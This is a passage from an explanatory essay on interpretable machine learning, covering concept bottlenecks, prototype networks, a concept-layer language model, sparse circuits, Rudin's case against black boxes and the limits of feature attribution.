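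In an example from Hwang and colleagues, a model predicts whether people will find a face attractive, using gender, smiling and high cheekbones. It outputs 1 if the person is smiling or has high cheekbones, so it outputs 1 for a photograph of a smiling man with high cheekbones. Changing only the smiling value to 0 leaves the output at 1 because of the cheekbones. But smiling raises the cheeks, and without the smile his cheekbones might not have looked high. Hwang and colleagues construct two causal accounts of how smiling affects cheekbones. Both fit the available data perfectly, and more data of the same kind could not show which is right. Yet the probability that the output would still be 1 without the smile is 0.3 under one account and 0.5 under the other.

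They prove exactly when this problem goes away. All models of a given design that fit the same data agree on the answer if and only if each concept the models use is either being changed or not an effect of a changed concept. For example, a model can answer the question about the smile if it uses only smiling and concepts that smiling doesn't affect, such as gender, age or hair colour. The designer needs to know only what the changed concept affects, not the full causal structure.

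Leaving out cheekbones can make the model less accurate, since they may help to predict the label. Hwang and colleagues tested this trade-off on images of coloured digits, where the digit influenced whether a bar appeared across the top. The model that used digit, colour and bar was the most accurate, but estimates from the data of what it would output if the digit changed were badly wrong. The estimates were right for the model that used only digit and colour.

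The theorem also counts against side channels like Espinosa Zarlenga's 500 free units. An image is an effect of every concept in it, so a model that takes information directly from the image cannot answer these questions consistently. A leaky concept value presumably causes the same problem, because it carries information from the image besides the concept itself.

### Prototype networks

Concept bottlenecks need people to label concepts. Prototype networks avoid this by comparing parts of a new image with parts of training images. Chen, Li and colleagues introduced the best-known one, ProtoPNet, in *This Looks Like That* (2019). Its explanation for classifying a bird as a cardinal might be that the bird's crest resembles one training cardinal's crest and its wing resembles another's.

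ProtoPNet first runs an ordinary convolutional network, which produces a list of activations for each location in the image. A prototype is a list of the same length. If d² is the squared distance between a location's activations and a prototype, their similarity is

s = log[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)]

where ε is a tiny number that keeps the result finite. With ε = 0.0001, the similarity is 9.2 for a perfect match, 2.4 at a squared distance of 0.1, 0.7 at 1 and 0.1 at 9. The network keeps the highest similarity that each prototype reaches anywhere in the image.

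Training can initially move the prototypes to any values, and a reader could not interpret arbitrary numbers. The algorithm therefore replaces each prototype with the activations of the nearest patch from a training image of the same class. This step, called projection, lets the software display a prototype as part of a real photograph.

The class score is a weighted sum of the similarities. If a new photograph has a similarity of 2.4 to the crest prototype and 0.7 to the wing prototype, and both have a weight of 1, they add 3.1 to the score for "cardinal". A final round of training pushes the weights between prototypes and other classes towards zero, so that the explanation for "cardinal" rests on the bird's resemblance to cardinal prototypes rather than its lack of resemblance to those of other species.

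The arithmetic is exact, but the explanation depends mostly on what "resembles" means. The network compares activations, and two patches can have similar activations without looking alike to a person. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues showed this in *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (2021) by adding noise too faint for people to notice, which made a prototype of a bird's head match a bird's stomach. They also found that JPEG compression, which hardly changes a picture's appearance, could affect the similarities. Even when a match looks sensible, a reader who sees two red crests side by side can't tell whether the network matched their colour, shape or texture. As a partial remedy, Nauta and colleagues proposed altering these properties one at a time and reporting how much each affects the similarity.

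The displayed patch can also mislead, because activations deep in a convolutional network depend on a much larger area of the image than the rectangle the software draws. A prototype that appears to show a crest may partly represent the branch below it.

*Birds Look Like Cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) describes two attacks on prototype networks. The first manipulates the prototypes so that a network can explain its classification of birds by their similarity to cars. This shows that a network can classify well with prototypes that make no sense, so good accuracy is no evidence of a good explanation. The attack is not a practical way to deceive users, because anyone who looked at the explanations would notice. The second attack plants a backdoor, so that a hidden trigger in the input changes the network's behaviour. Baniecki and Biecek also warn that pictures encourage confirmation bias,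 because people who see two similar patches readily assume that they have understood the decision.

They also discuss concept bottleneck models as a defence, because a unit trained to match a named concept is harder to repurpose than an unnamed prototype. That defence probably depends on preventing leakage. Parisini and colleagues cite work by Lai and colleagues in which leakage made backdoor attacks on concept-based models easier.

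### A language model with a concept layer

Steerling-8B, the language model from Guide Labs that came with the five-condition definition, applies the bottleneck idea to text. It has about 8 billion parameters. A large transformer, the type of network behind most language models, first turns the text into a list of numbers h for each position. In an ordinary model, a final layer converts h directly into a score for every possible token, meaning a word or part of a word. Madsen and colleagues insert a layer that writes h as a sum of concept directions plus a remainder. In simplified form, the score for token y is

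score(y) = Σᵢ aᵢ (eᵢ · W_y) + r · W_y

where aᵢ is the amount of concept i, eᵢ is its direction, W_y is the final layer's list of weights for the token, and r is the residual, everything that the concepts leave out. To amplify or suppress a concept, a user changes aᵢ.

Because the final layer is linear, the contributions always add up to the score, even when the named concepts explain little of it. Suppose that the token "goal" gets 1.5 from a sports concept, −0.5 from a law concept and 4 from the residual. The total is exactly 5, but most of it comes from the residual, which has no named meaning. The residual is a side channel like the 500 free units in the bird model, so a reader learns more when less of the prediction passes through it. Madsen and colleagues report that with larger training runs, more of the prediction passes through concepts instead of the residual.

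No existing library had enough concepts for general text, so Guide Labs built one called Atlas. The company's software extracted hundreds of millions of free-form tags from millions of documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts. A trained annotator model then labelled over a trillion tokens of text, one passage at a time. Koh and colleagues took their X-ray concepts from radiologists' assessments, but Steerling-8B learned from another model's labels, so it may also have learned that model's mistakes.

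The model also differs from most in generating text by diffusion. It learns to restore tokens that have been replaced by a mask, and its training includes masked tokens at every position. Feature attribution can therefore use the mask to represent a missing word, as a reference input that, unlike greyed-out pixels in an image, is common in training.

Madsen and colleagues make their boldest claims about scale. They trained diffusion models and standard next-token models, with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of compute. They found that the concept layer slightly shifted the exponents that describe how model size and training data should grow with compute. The shift was the same across the range, and they conclude that the performance penalty for interpretability doesn't grow with scale. But those exponents describe how best to divide compute between model size and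 training data, so the difference in loss between matching models measures the penalty more directly. Their measures of interpretability also improved with compute. For example, the models predicted concepts more accurately, and their concept directions agreed better with the labels.

Steerling-8B trained on 1.35 trillion tokens in its two main stages. Its average benchmark performance was within about 10% of that of open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times more compute. This comparison can't isolate any performance loss caused by the concept layer, because a model with less training should do worse anyway. But the results show that a model with a concept layer can be reasonably capable. Earlier bottleneck models, built for a few hundred bird species, could not show this.

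Guide Labs also ran a study to see whether human annotators could interpret the concepts in the library. This is necessary because knowing a concept's exact contribution doesn't explain an output if people can't tell what the concept means. But a label can be clear to people even if the model's value for that concept contains leaked information about something else. To check for that, researchers would have to compare the values with the labels on new text, or rewrite a passage to change one concept, as CEBaB does with restaurant reviews, and see whether the output changes by the stated contribution.

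All of these results, including the measures of interpretability, come from the developer. The claims about the residual and the concept labels matter most to anyone who wants to rely on the model's explanations, and independent researchers could test them with far less compute than it took to train the model.

### Weight-sparse transformers

The concept layer holds only about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. A reader can see that a sports concept raised the score for "goal", but not how the transformer decided that the passage was about sport. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make that kind of computation readable in *Weight-sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (November 2025).

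Researchers trained small transformers while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each unit connects to only a few others. They did not assign meanings to the units in advance. To explain how a model does a particular task, they removed as many units as they could while it still did the task well, replacing each removed unit's activation with its average value. They call the remaining units and connections a circuit.

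One task was to close a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit for this task, one unit detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. An attention step then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string, where the model outputs the matching mark. A person can follow every step, and deleting the circuit's parts destroys the model's ability to do the task. The circuit is therefore much stronger evidence about the computation than a concept's name and its contribution to the score.

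Gao and colleagues also estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute than ordinary models of similar ability. Making the weights sparser produced simpler circuits but less capable models. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers had difficulty keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, a small fraction of Steerling-8B's 8 billion parameters. The researchers' circuits cover simple tasks chosen in advance, whereas Steerling-8B produces a list of concept contributions for any text it generates.

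Guide Labs and OpenAI both report that scale helps, but in different ways. Guide Labs found that concepts became easier to predict and separate as training scaled up, but this is weak evidence about whether the transformer beneath them became easier to follow. OpenAI found that a larger sparse model could match a smaller one's ability with a simpler circuit. Gao and colleagues have also begun to train sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with learned links between their activations, hoping to use the sparse model to explain the ordinary one. If that works, the sparse model would become a surrogate, and researchers would again have to test whether its explanation is faithful to the model people use.

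## The argument for replacing black boxes with interpretable models

Anyone who explains a model through a surrogate has to ask whether the surrogate is faithful. In her 2018 paper, which a journal published in 2019, Rudin argues that developers should avoid the problem in high-stakes decisions by using a model that needs no surrogate. Her argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A post-hoc explanation can't match a black box completely. If it did, it would be the model, and nobody would need the black box.
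2. An explanation that doesn't match the model is dangerous when the stakes are high.
3. An interpretable model of about the same accuracy usually exists.
4. Developers can find that model at an acceptable cost.
5. Developers should therefore use it instead of explaining a black box.

### True but incomplete explanations

Rudin writes that explanations "must be wrong". This is nearly right for surrogates, because a surrogate simple enough to read will disagree with a complicated model somewhere.

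But many explanations aren't surrogates. The statement "with an income of £65,000 and the rest of the form unchanged, the model approves this applicant" is completely true of the loan model, even though it describes only a small part of the model's behaviour, and one query is enough to check it. For a small neural network, exact search methods can even prove statements about many inputs at once, such as that the network refuses every applicant within a certain distance of this one.

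In an appendix, Rudin gives a similar example of a model with hundreds of conditions, any one of which leads to refusal. One condition is a recent delinquency combined with a high percentage of delinquent accounts. The model refuses everyone who meets it, whatever else is in their file, so the condition fully accounts for the refusal even though the applicant sees only a tiny part of the model. Rudin presents this as an advantage of rule-based models, but partial statements about an uninterpretable model can be just as true.

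The premise should therefore be that a post-hoc explanation is either wrong somewhere or incomplete. This weaker premise still counts against black boxes. A true counterfactual about income doesn't show the applicant whether the model also uses race, which someone who can read the whole model can check.

### When a mismatch is dangerous

Rudin's main example of a harmful explanation concerns COMPAS, which American courts use to predict re-arrest. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, with race as one of the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all. If so, the linear model could have given race a weight to make up for fitting age badly. Unequal results for different groups would be a problem even if COMPAS ignored race, but a different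 problem from basing its scores on race.

She also argues that if an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, so people can trust neither the explanations nor the model. This goes too far, because developers can test a model's accuracy on new cases without explaining it. However, such tests can miss a mistake when the new cases contain the same misleading pattern that caused it. The pneumonia model by Caruana and colleagues (2015) scored asthma as protective because of such a pattern, and this mistake would have improved its measured accuracy on new records from the same hospitals.

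Doctors can spot such a mistake in a readable model, but a post-hoc explanation might have caught it too. Rudin describes a neural network that relied on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which identified the type of machine, and she concedes that an explanation would have exposed this. An explanation that raises a false suspicion does little harm, because a researcher can cover the word and see whether the output changes. It is much riskier to conclude from a reassuring explanation that a model has no such fault.

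Some of the dangers Rudin describes come from a model's size or secrecy rather than from its being hard to interpret. If each of the 130 or so inputs to COMPAS has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of people will have at least one error in their file, compared with 3% for a model with three inputs. A readable linear model with 130 inputs would have the same problem. Rudin also points out that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, which judges may not know. The company could tell them by publishing a list of the inputs.

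### A rule list for re-arrest

The best-known evidence that a simple model can be accurate enough is the short rule list that Rudin sets against COMPAS. An algorithm called CORELS found it in under a minute, using data from Broward County, Florida:

- if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years;
- otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest;
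- otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest;
- otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin reports that the list and COMPAS have similar rates of true and false positives and negatives. The list makes it easy to see rules that someone might object to, such as its prediction that every man aged 18 to 20 will be arrested again, even if he has no prior offences.

The comparison shows that courts gain little accuracy from paying for a secret model with 130 inputs. It doesn't show that a rule list can match the best machine-learning model, because COMPAS is not a machine-learning model. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if its owner published it. To support the broader claim, Rudin cites other studies in which standard and interpretable machine-learning methods predicted re-arrest about equally well.

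### The Rashomon effect

Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect that simple, accurate models exist. For many datasets, very different models fit about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a murder. The Rashomon set contains every model of a given type whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best model's.

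Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) explain in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* why a large Rashomon set probably contains simple models. Suppose that every complicated model has a simple model within distance δ, where distance measures how much their outputs differ. If every model in the ball of radius δ around a complicated model is accurate, the nearby simple model must be accurate too. A Rashomon set with room for four such balls that don't overlap therefore contains at least four simple models.

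Data are noisy when, for example, two applicants with identical records can have different outcomes, so that no model can predict both. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) show in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that noisier data lead to larger Rashomon sets, relative to the number of possible models. This happens because complicated models overfit noisy data, so analysts switch to a simpler type, and a larger share of the models of that type are about equally good.

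None of this guarantees that a simple, accurate model exists. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves that one exists under certain assumptions, but those assumptions can fail. Suppose there is no noise, the output is 1 when an odd number of ten yes/no features are present, and all combinations are equally common. A decision tree needs 1,024 leaves to compute this exactly, and an additive model can't do better than guessing. Any accurate model must closely match this function, so a small tree can't be accurate either.

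In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO provided a practical test by releasing loan data for a competition. It asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but an additive model won one of the prizes. Rudin and colleagues later compared several models on the data using AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who defaulted than to a randomly chosen person who didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

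| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Additive risk model | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% | 0.792 |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 0.789 |
| Random forest | 69.7% | 0.757 |

Apart from the random forest, the models' results differ by less than each result varies between test samples. A decision tree with only seven leaves also reached about 72% accuracy. Rudin and colleagues note that the people in this dataset seem unusually hard to predict, and take the result as a sign that interpretable models will do well on many other problems. But according to their own theory, unpredictable outcomes favour simple models, so this dataset was probably an easy test for such models.

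Equally accurate models can also give different reasons. When the researchers scrambled an external risk estimate, loss rose by 18% for the boosted trees but only 1% for the additive model. Rudin and colleagues see this variety as an opportunity. They describe software that found 1,365 good decision trees for the COMPAS data, from which an expert could pick one that is fairer or makes more sense. As with reference inputs, a lender could instead pick whichever model suits it, and the reasons would still be faithful to that model.

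### Recent benchmarks on tables

A larger comparison supports Rudin's claim about accuracy, at least for additive models. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) tested six models on 40 datasets. An explainable boosting machine had the highest average AUC, at 0.919, while LightGBM and XGBoost, two popular kinds of boosted trees, each averaged 0.917. On the 24 real-world datasets, LightGBM led 0.909 to 0.908, a difference that would rarely justify using a model people can't interpret.

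However, the most accurate interpretable models may not be very readable. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, objects that the curves and heat maps from explainable boosting machines are often so irregular that practitioners can't interpret them or check them against what they know. His own model, which allows only simple shapes, was about as accurate as standard additive models on six benchmarks and came close to those that include pairs of features. In the comparison on 40 datasets, the two models designed to be compact trailed the leaders by 0.6 to 1.4 points of AUC (where 100 is perfect). Rudin's premise requires a single model that is both accurate and readable, so the accuracy of a boosting machine and the readability of a separate seven-leaf tree don't support it.

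Tabular foundation models present a newer challenge. They are neural networks that learn in advance from a huge number of tables, most of them artificial. A lender can give such a model its past cases and get predictions for new applicants without training anything. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 types of model, including explainable boosting machines, on 51 datasets selected by hand from 1,053. Boosted trees were still strong, but foundation models did best on the smaller datasets.

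TabArena ranks models by Elo, a rating system based on how often each model beats the others. A default random forest is rated 1,000, and a lead of 400 points means an expected win rate of 91%. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a rating of 1,676 for its own foundation model, only 11th of 99 methods. Its 676-point lead over the default random forest implies an expected win rate of about 98% against it.

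These results are hard to reconcile with the claim in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) that complicated neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems because they can't. Neural networks now win regularly on tables of real data. But Elo ratings are based on wins regardless of their margin, so a model that was better by 0.001 on every dataset would have an excellent rating. For a decision about one applicant, the size of the improvement matters more than the ranking.

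Foundation models may also help to build interpretable models. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, which uses a foundation model to generate the curves of an additive model in a single step. The lender would then use the curves, and nobody would need to understand the network that produced them.

### Images and text

The evidence for equal accuracy is much weaker for images and text. In 2018 Rudin pointed to prototype networks that were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they came from. Rudin and Carlson went further in *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), writing that people can "pretty much always" find an accurate interpretable model, even for deep neural networks. By 2025 Rudin had narrowed her claim. She writes that complicated networks dominate images and language, and she limits her argument from the Rashomon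 effect to noisy problems. Image labels have little noise because, for example, a photograph of a chair always contains a chair.

The argument from the Rashomon effect depends on simple models being able to approximate complicated ones, as well as on noisy outcomes. This is plausible when the inputs are things like income and missed payments, but not when they are pixels. Suppose a hospital wants to predict from an X-ray whether a patient's arthritis will get worse. The outcome is noisy, so many models may be about equally accurate, but none of them is likely to be a short formula based on individual pixels.

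Developers can give a network readable parts, but the results are mixed. Concept bottleneck models lost accuracy when classifying birds but not when reading X-rays, and prototypes don't show what the network matched. For images and text, developers usually have to choose between partly readable models, and they still need to test how faithful the readable parts are.

### The cost of a readable model

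Rudin admits that interpretable models can take more work, because the best small tree or scorecard is hard to compute and someone has to know the subject well enough to choose meaningful features. But she argues that this work is worth doing to avoid a flawed high-stakes decision. Computing time is also often modest. The seven-leaf tree for the FICO data, for example, took 8.1 seconds.

Readability can also improve accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, including manhole fires, from messy records that went back to the nineteenth century. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Accuracy improved more when engineers could read a model, notice errors in the data and suggest better features. Benchmarks don't measure this benefit because they keep the data fixed. But her team had engineers to consult and time to revise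 the model, and she concedes that many organisations lack analysts who can do such work.

Developers may also have to try several interpretable methods, because it is hard to know in advance which one to use. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared 16 of them on 216 datasets. For predicting numbers, explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, usually did best. For yes/no decisions such as approving a loan, there was no stable ranking, and a dataset's characteristics didn't predict which method would do best. Methods that explicitly search for small models also took much longer to train.

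Rudin suggests two possible rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter rule would ban black boxes whenever an interpretable model performs as well. The weaker one would require companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The stricter rule depends on what counts as "as well". On the 24 real datasets, the boosting machine would meet that standard if the law allowed a difference of 0.01 in AUC, but not if it allowed only 0.001. The weaker rule is easier to defend, because it makes companies look for an alternative and lets others judge whether the extra accuracy is worth it.

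### The case for keeping black boxes

Companies have a commercial reason to keep their models secret. Rudin thinks only policy can change this, since nobody would pay for a three-rule list that they could copy. She suggests paying developers a lump sum to publish a model. Secrecy also makes a model harder to game. Rudin replies that a well-designed credit score should rise only when the applicant becomes more likely to repay. That may work for a score based on missed payments, but a fraud detector that looks for a certain pattern of purchases would stop working if criminals knew the pattern.

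Another argument is that explanations for black boxes are more flexible. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who created LIME, accept in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* that interpretable models are sometimes just as accurate, but they call using only such models "often a severe limitation". With an explanation method that works on any model, a developer can change the model without changing what users see, compare two models in the same terms, and give experts and customers different explanations.

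The comparison also assumes that interpretability is a single property that a model either has or lacks. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, ask whether all models called interpretable are equally interpretable, and whether every application needs the same kind of interpretability. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) summarises a study of public-policy problems that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. That finding supports Rudin's argument, but the study's other finding, that interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain, does not support it. In the apartment-price experiments, showing people a model's weights sometimes made them worse at correcting its mistakes.

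These doubts are a reason not to assume that a readable model will help everyone who uses it. They are a weaker reason to prefer a black box of equal accuracy, because developers can compute attributions and counterfactuals for readable models too. For a linear model or a small tree, these explanations are often exact and quick to compute, and an auditor can check them against the model itself.

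## How the kinds of explanation differ from feature attribution and from one another

The names of these explanations describe different properties. "Counterfactual" describes the form of the answer, which is a change that would have led to another output, whereas feature attribution gives each feature a number. "Concept" describes the vocabulary, such as stripes or bone spurs instead of pixels. "Intrinsic" describes the source, which is the model's own computation. Only "intrinsic" is the opposite of "post-hoc", so the labels can be combined. For example, developers can compute both attributions and counterfactuals for a readable model.

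| | Intrinsic | Post-hoc |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers for input features | Points on the lender's card | SHAP values for a neural network |
| Numbers for concepts | Steerling-8B's concept contributions | TCAV scores |
| A change to input features | An income threshold worked out from the loan formula | A counterfactual found by gradient search |
| A change to concepts | A bone spur switched off in a concept bottleneck model | A sparse autoencoder's concept set to zero, which changes the label |

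Feature attribution is in the top row. Its form and vocabulary are fixed, but it needn't be post hoc. For example, the declined applicant's points on the lender's card are attributions measured from zero, and they are part of the card's own calculation.

### One refusal, several answers

The declined applicant's three features each have an attribution of −0.4 relative to the average applicant, but changing them one at a time has very different results.

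| Change to the form | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | Refuse |
| Income from 40 to the average, 50 | −0.6 | Refuse |
| Missed payments from 1 to the average, 0.5 | −0.6 | Refuse |
| Years in job from 2 to the average, 6 | −0.6 | Refuse |
| Missed payments from 1 to 0 | −0.2 | Refuse |
| Income from 40 to 65 | 0 | Approve |
| Years in job from 2 to 12 | 0 | Approve |

The attributions are correct, since moving any one feature to its average adds 0.4. But the applicant needs another 1.0, and how much a feature can add depends on its weight and on how far it can move. Removing the applicant's only missed payment adds 0.8. Income has a much smaller weight per unit but no upper limit, so a large enough raise makes up the shortfall.

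The two kinds of answer agree if the counterfactual is the reference input. Against an applicant with an income of 65 and the same other details, income has an attribution of −1.0 and the other features have 0. Against the nearest approved applicant (40, 0, 4), the missed payment has −0.8 and years in the job has −0.2. The attributions then show how much each change in the counterfactual affects the model's output. A concept explanation would add little here, because the columns of a loan form are already things people recognise.

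### When attributions do no better than guessing

With a linear model, the applicant could work out the remedies from the attributions. Dividing income's attribution of −0.4 by its distance from the reference (40 − 50 = −10) gives its weight, 0.04. At that weight, an extra 25 of income adds the missing 1.0. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that no way of reading attributions is reliable for this purpose once the model is flexible enough.

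The theorem covers every attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over the reference inputs. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of functions that each take one feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients for reasonably smooth models.

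The theorem also needs two assumptions. First, some of the reference inputs must lie outside the range the user is asking about. If the user asks about incomes within 5 of the applicant's, for example, some reference incomes must differ from the applicant's by more than 5. Second, the possible models must include ones that behave in any specified way inside that range and follow straight lines outside it. Ordinary ReLU networks meet this second condition unless they are very small.

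Suppose the user wants to know which of two behaviours a model has inside the range, and decides by some rule that looks only at the attributions. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the lowest probability, across all models with one behaviour, that the rule is right about the model. Sensitivity is the same measure for models with the other behaviour. A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, and no rule can guarantee a better combination than guessing.

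Two invented models illustrate the proof. Both give the applicant a score of −1.0 at an income of £40,000 and −0.6 at the reference income of £50,000, if nothing else changes. In the first model, the score rises steadily and reaches −0.8 at £45,000, while in the second it falls to −1.2 at £45,000 and then climbs steeply. Income has an attribution of −0.4 in both, yet a raise of £5,000 helps under the first and hurts under the second. Any rule based only on the attributions must give the same answer for both models, so making it more likely to be right about one makes it more likely to be wrong about the other. The general proof keeps the model's behaviour near the input fixed and varies the slope of a line further away. This changes the average output over the reference inputs, so the attribution can take any value.

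This is a worst-case result. Bilodeau and colleagues also make a weaker claim about averages. For functions of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution, they state that the attribution and the slope at x = 1 have different signs between 25% and 50% of the time. But their proof assumes that the reference inputs average 0, which the stated conditions don't require. With n = 2 and a single reference input of 0.9, the signs disagree less than 1% of the time.

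They also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten neural networks for each. One task was to tell whether raising a feature by up to 10% of its range would increase the output more than lowering it. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance almost everywhere. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (an average of gradients at slightly altered inputs) did better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method performed close to chance on images.

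The experiments relied on reading a high attribution as a sign that raising the feature helps. This reading is wrong even for the loan model, where income has a negative attribution but raising income helps. So some of the poor results come from misreading attributions, a mistake people also make in practice. The theorem is stronger evidence because it shows that no reading of attributions is guaranteed to be correct.

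Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. If its output can't change faster than a known rate, any large change spans enough inputs for random queries to find it. They calculate that, under particular limits on the size of the change and the model's rate of change, about 20,000 queries would have an over 90% chance of detecting whether ten pixels matter, though the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features. A counterfactual search also queries the model. The theorem doesn't apply to its result, that an income of 65 brings approval, because the model has actually produced that output.

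### Shapley values and additive models

For one class of readable models, attributions recover the model itself. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, show that if a model is a sum of curves, one per feature, then

φᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − average of fᵢ over the reference inputs

In this case, adding feature i to a set of known features changes only the term fᵢ, because every other term stays the same. The change is therefore the same in every ordering, and the average equals that change. This holds however the features are correlated, provided the software fills in missing features by replacement instead of conditioning on the known ones. If an analyst plots the Shapley values for years in the job against the years themselves, for many applicants, the result is the model's own curve, shifted up or down by a constant.

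This is consistent with the proof by Bilodeau and colleagues, even though the models they construct are also sums of curves. A single Shapley value gives only the height of a curve at one point, and the applicant wanted to know its slope. If an analyst plotted the values for people with incomes from 40 to 50, the plot for one of the two invented models would dip at 45. An auditor with thousands of attributions can therefore learn more than an applicant with one set.

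Bordt and von Luxburg extend the link to any model by allowing terms for groups of features. If v(L) is the output when only the features in L are known, the term for a group S is

f_S = Σ over all L within S of (−1)^(|S| − |L|) v(L)

v must be defined so that v of all the features is the model's output and v(L) depends only on the values of the features in L. The terms then add up to the output because v(L) cancels whenever L leaves out at least one feature. It appears in the term of every group that contains L, including L itself, with a plus sign in half of these terms and a minus sign in the other half, so only v of the full set remains.

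A model might compute the product x₁ × x₂, with both features equal to 1 and a reference value of 0 for each. Raising only one feature from 0 to 1 leaves the product at 0, so the terms for single features are 0 and the term for the pair is 1. Ordinary Shapley values split the pair's term equally, giving each feature 0.5. They give the same values for 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, which has no joint term. But setting one feature to 0 lowers the product to 0 and the sum only to 0.5, so the Shapley values alone are not enough to predict the effect of that change.

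Bordt and von Luxburg therefore propose n-Shapley values, which report separate terms for groups of up to n features. These recover any additive model whose interactions each involve at most n features. The explanations can be long, since ten features can need 1,023 terms besides the constant. A random forest they examined for predicting incomes relied heavily on large groups of features. The correspondence with additive models is much more useful for models that were already nearly readable than for others.

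### Necessary and sufficient features

The missed payment and the income of 40 have equal attributions, but only the income is necessary for the refusal, in the sense that changing it alone can reverse the decision. Neither is sufficient, because other changes can lead to approval while it stays the same. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, define both properties as shares of cases:

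- necessity is how often the output changes when only this feature changes;
- sufficiency is how often the output stays the same when this feature keeps its value and everything else varies.

The definitions assume that features can change independently. The definitions come from Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causes, which concerns what caused a particular event, here the model's output. Mothilal and colleagues argue that counterfactual methods look for necessary features, while LIME and SHAP tend to favour sufficient ones. They support this by comparing the formulas rather than proving a theorem, and the comparison is loose. For example, the missed payment gets a third of the total attribution but is neither necessary nor sufficient.

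Their measurements suggest that this is common. They took 200 cases from each of three income or credit datasets, ranked the features by LIME or SHAP, and tested the top three with counterfactual software. In a German credit dataset with 20 features, changing only one of the top three produced fewer than half of the requested counterfactuals, and often fewer than 30%. Changing the other 17 together produced nearly all of them. Sufficiency was near zero in this dataset, because the software could almost always find counterfactuals with a top feature held fixed. It was below 20% even in a loan dataset where one feature, the lender's own grade, dominated.

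Comparing one feature with 17 is hardly fair. The measure also counts only distinct counterfactuals, and a yes/no feature has only one other value, so it can score at most 25% when four are requested. But changing the top three features together didn't always produce a counterfactual either. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) likewise reports that many post-hoc methods fail to identify necessary or sufficient features reliably.

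Changing several features together can have a different effect from changing each one alone. Removing the missed payment doesn't get the applicant approved, but removing it and adding two years in the job does. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) therefore measures necessity and sufficiency for subsets of features, which can detect such combinations.

Counterfactuals can also produce attributions. Mothilal and colleagues score each feature by the share of counterfactuals that change it. The applicant's three counterfactuals are (40, 0, 4), (40, 1, 12) and (65, 1, 2), so years in the job scores 2/3 and the other features 1/3 each. In the German data, scores of this kind from DiCE correlated below 0.25 with those from LIME or SHAP. On a model that predicts hospital admission from over 200 features, DiCE ranked triage information highest, LIME the patient's main complaint,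 and SHAP demographic details. LIME and SHAP are both feature attribution methods, so explanations of the same kind can disagree as much as explanations of different kinds.

### Hard cases

Suppose a decision tree refuses an applicant at the question "Is income at least £60,000?", and the other branch leads to approval. The counterfactual, that the applicant would have been approved with an income of at least £60,000, is intrinsic because anyone can read it from the tree. Identifying the nearest approved applicant is post-hoc, because the tree contains no measure of distance and someone has to choose one and search the leaves. A reader can still check the result against the tree.

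A counterfactual can be about a concept, as in "Without the bone spur, the grade would have been 1." In a concept bottleneck model, this explanation is intrinsic if people can read the function that turns concepts into grades. It covers only that last step. Other concept values might also change in an X-ray of the same knee without a spur, and the unreadable network that turns X-rays into concepts would have to compute them. For an ordinary network, the same explanation is post-hoc because researchers have to find the concept after training.

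LIME's surrogate, the fitted line, is as readable as the loan formula, but it is post-hoc because the network never uses it. If the lender discarded the network and made decisions with the line, the line would be intrinsically interpretable.

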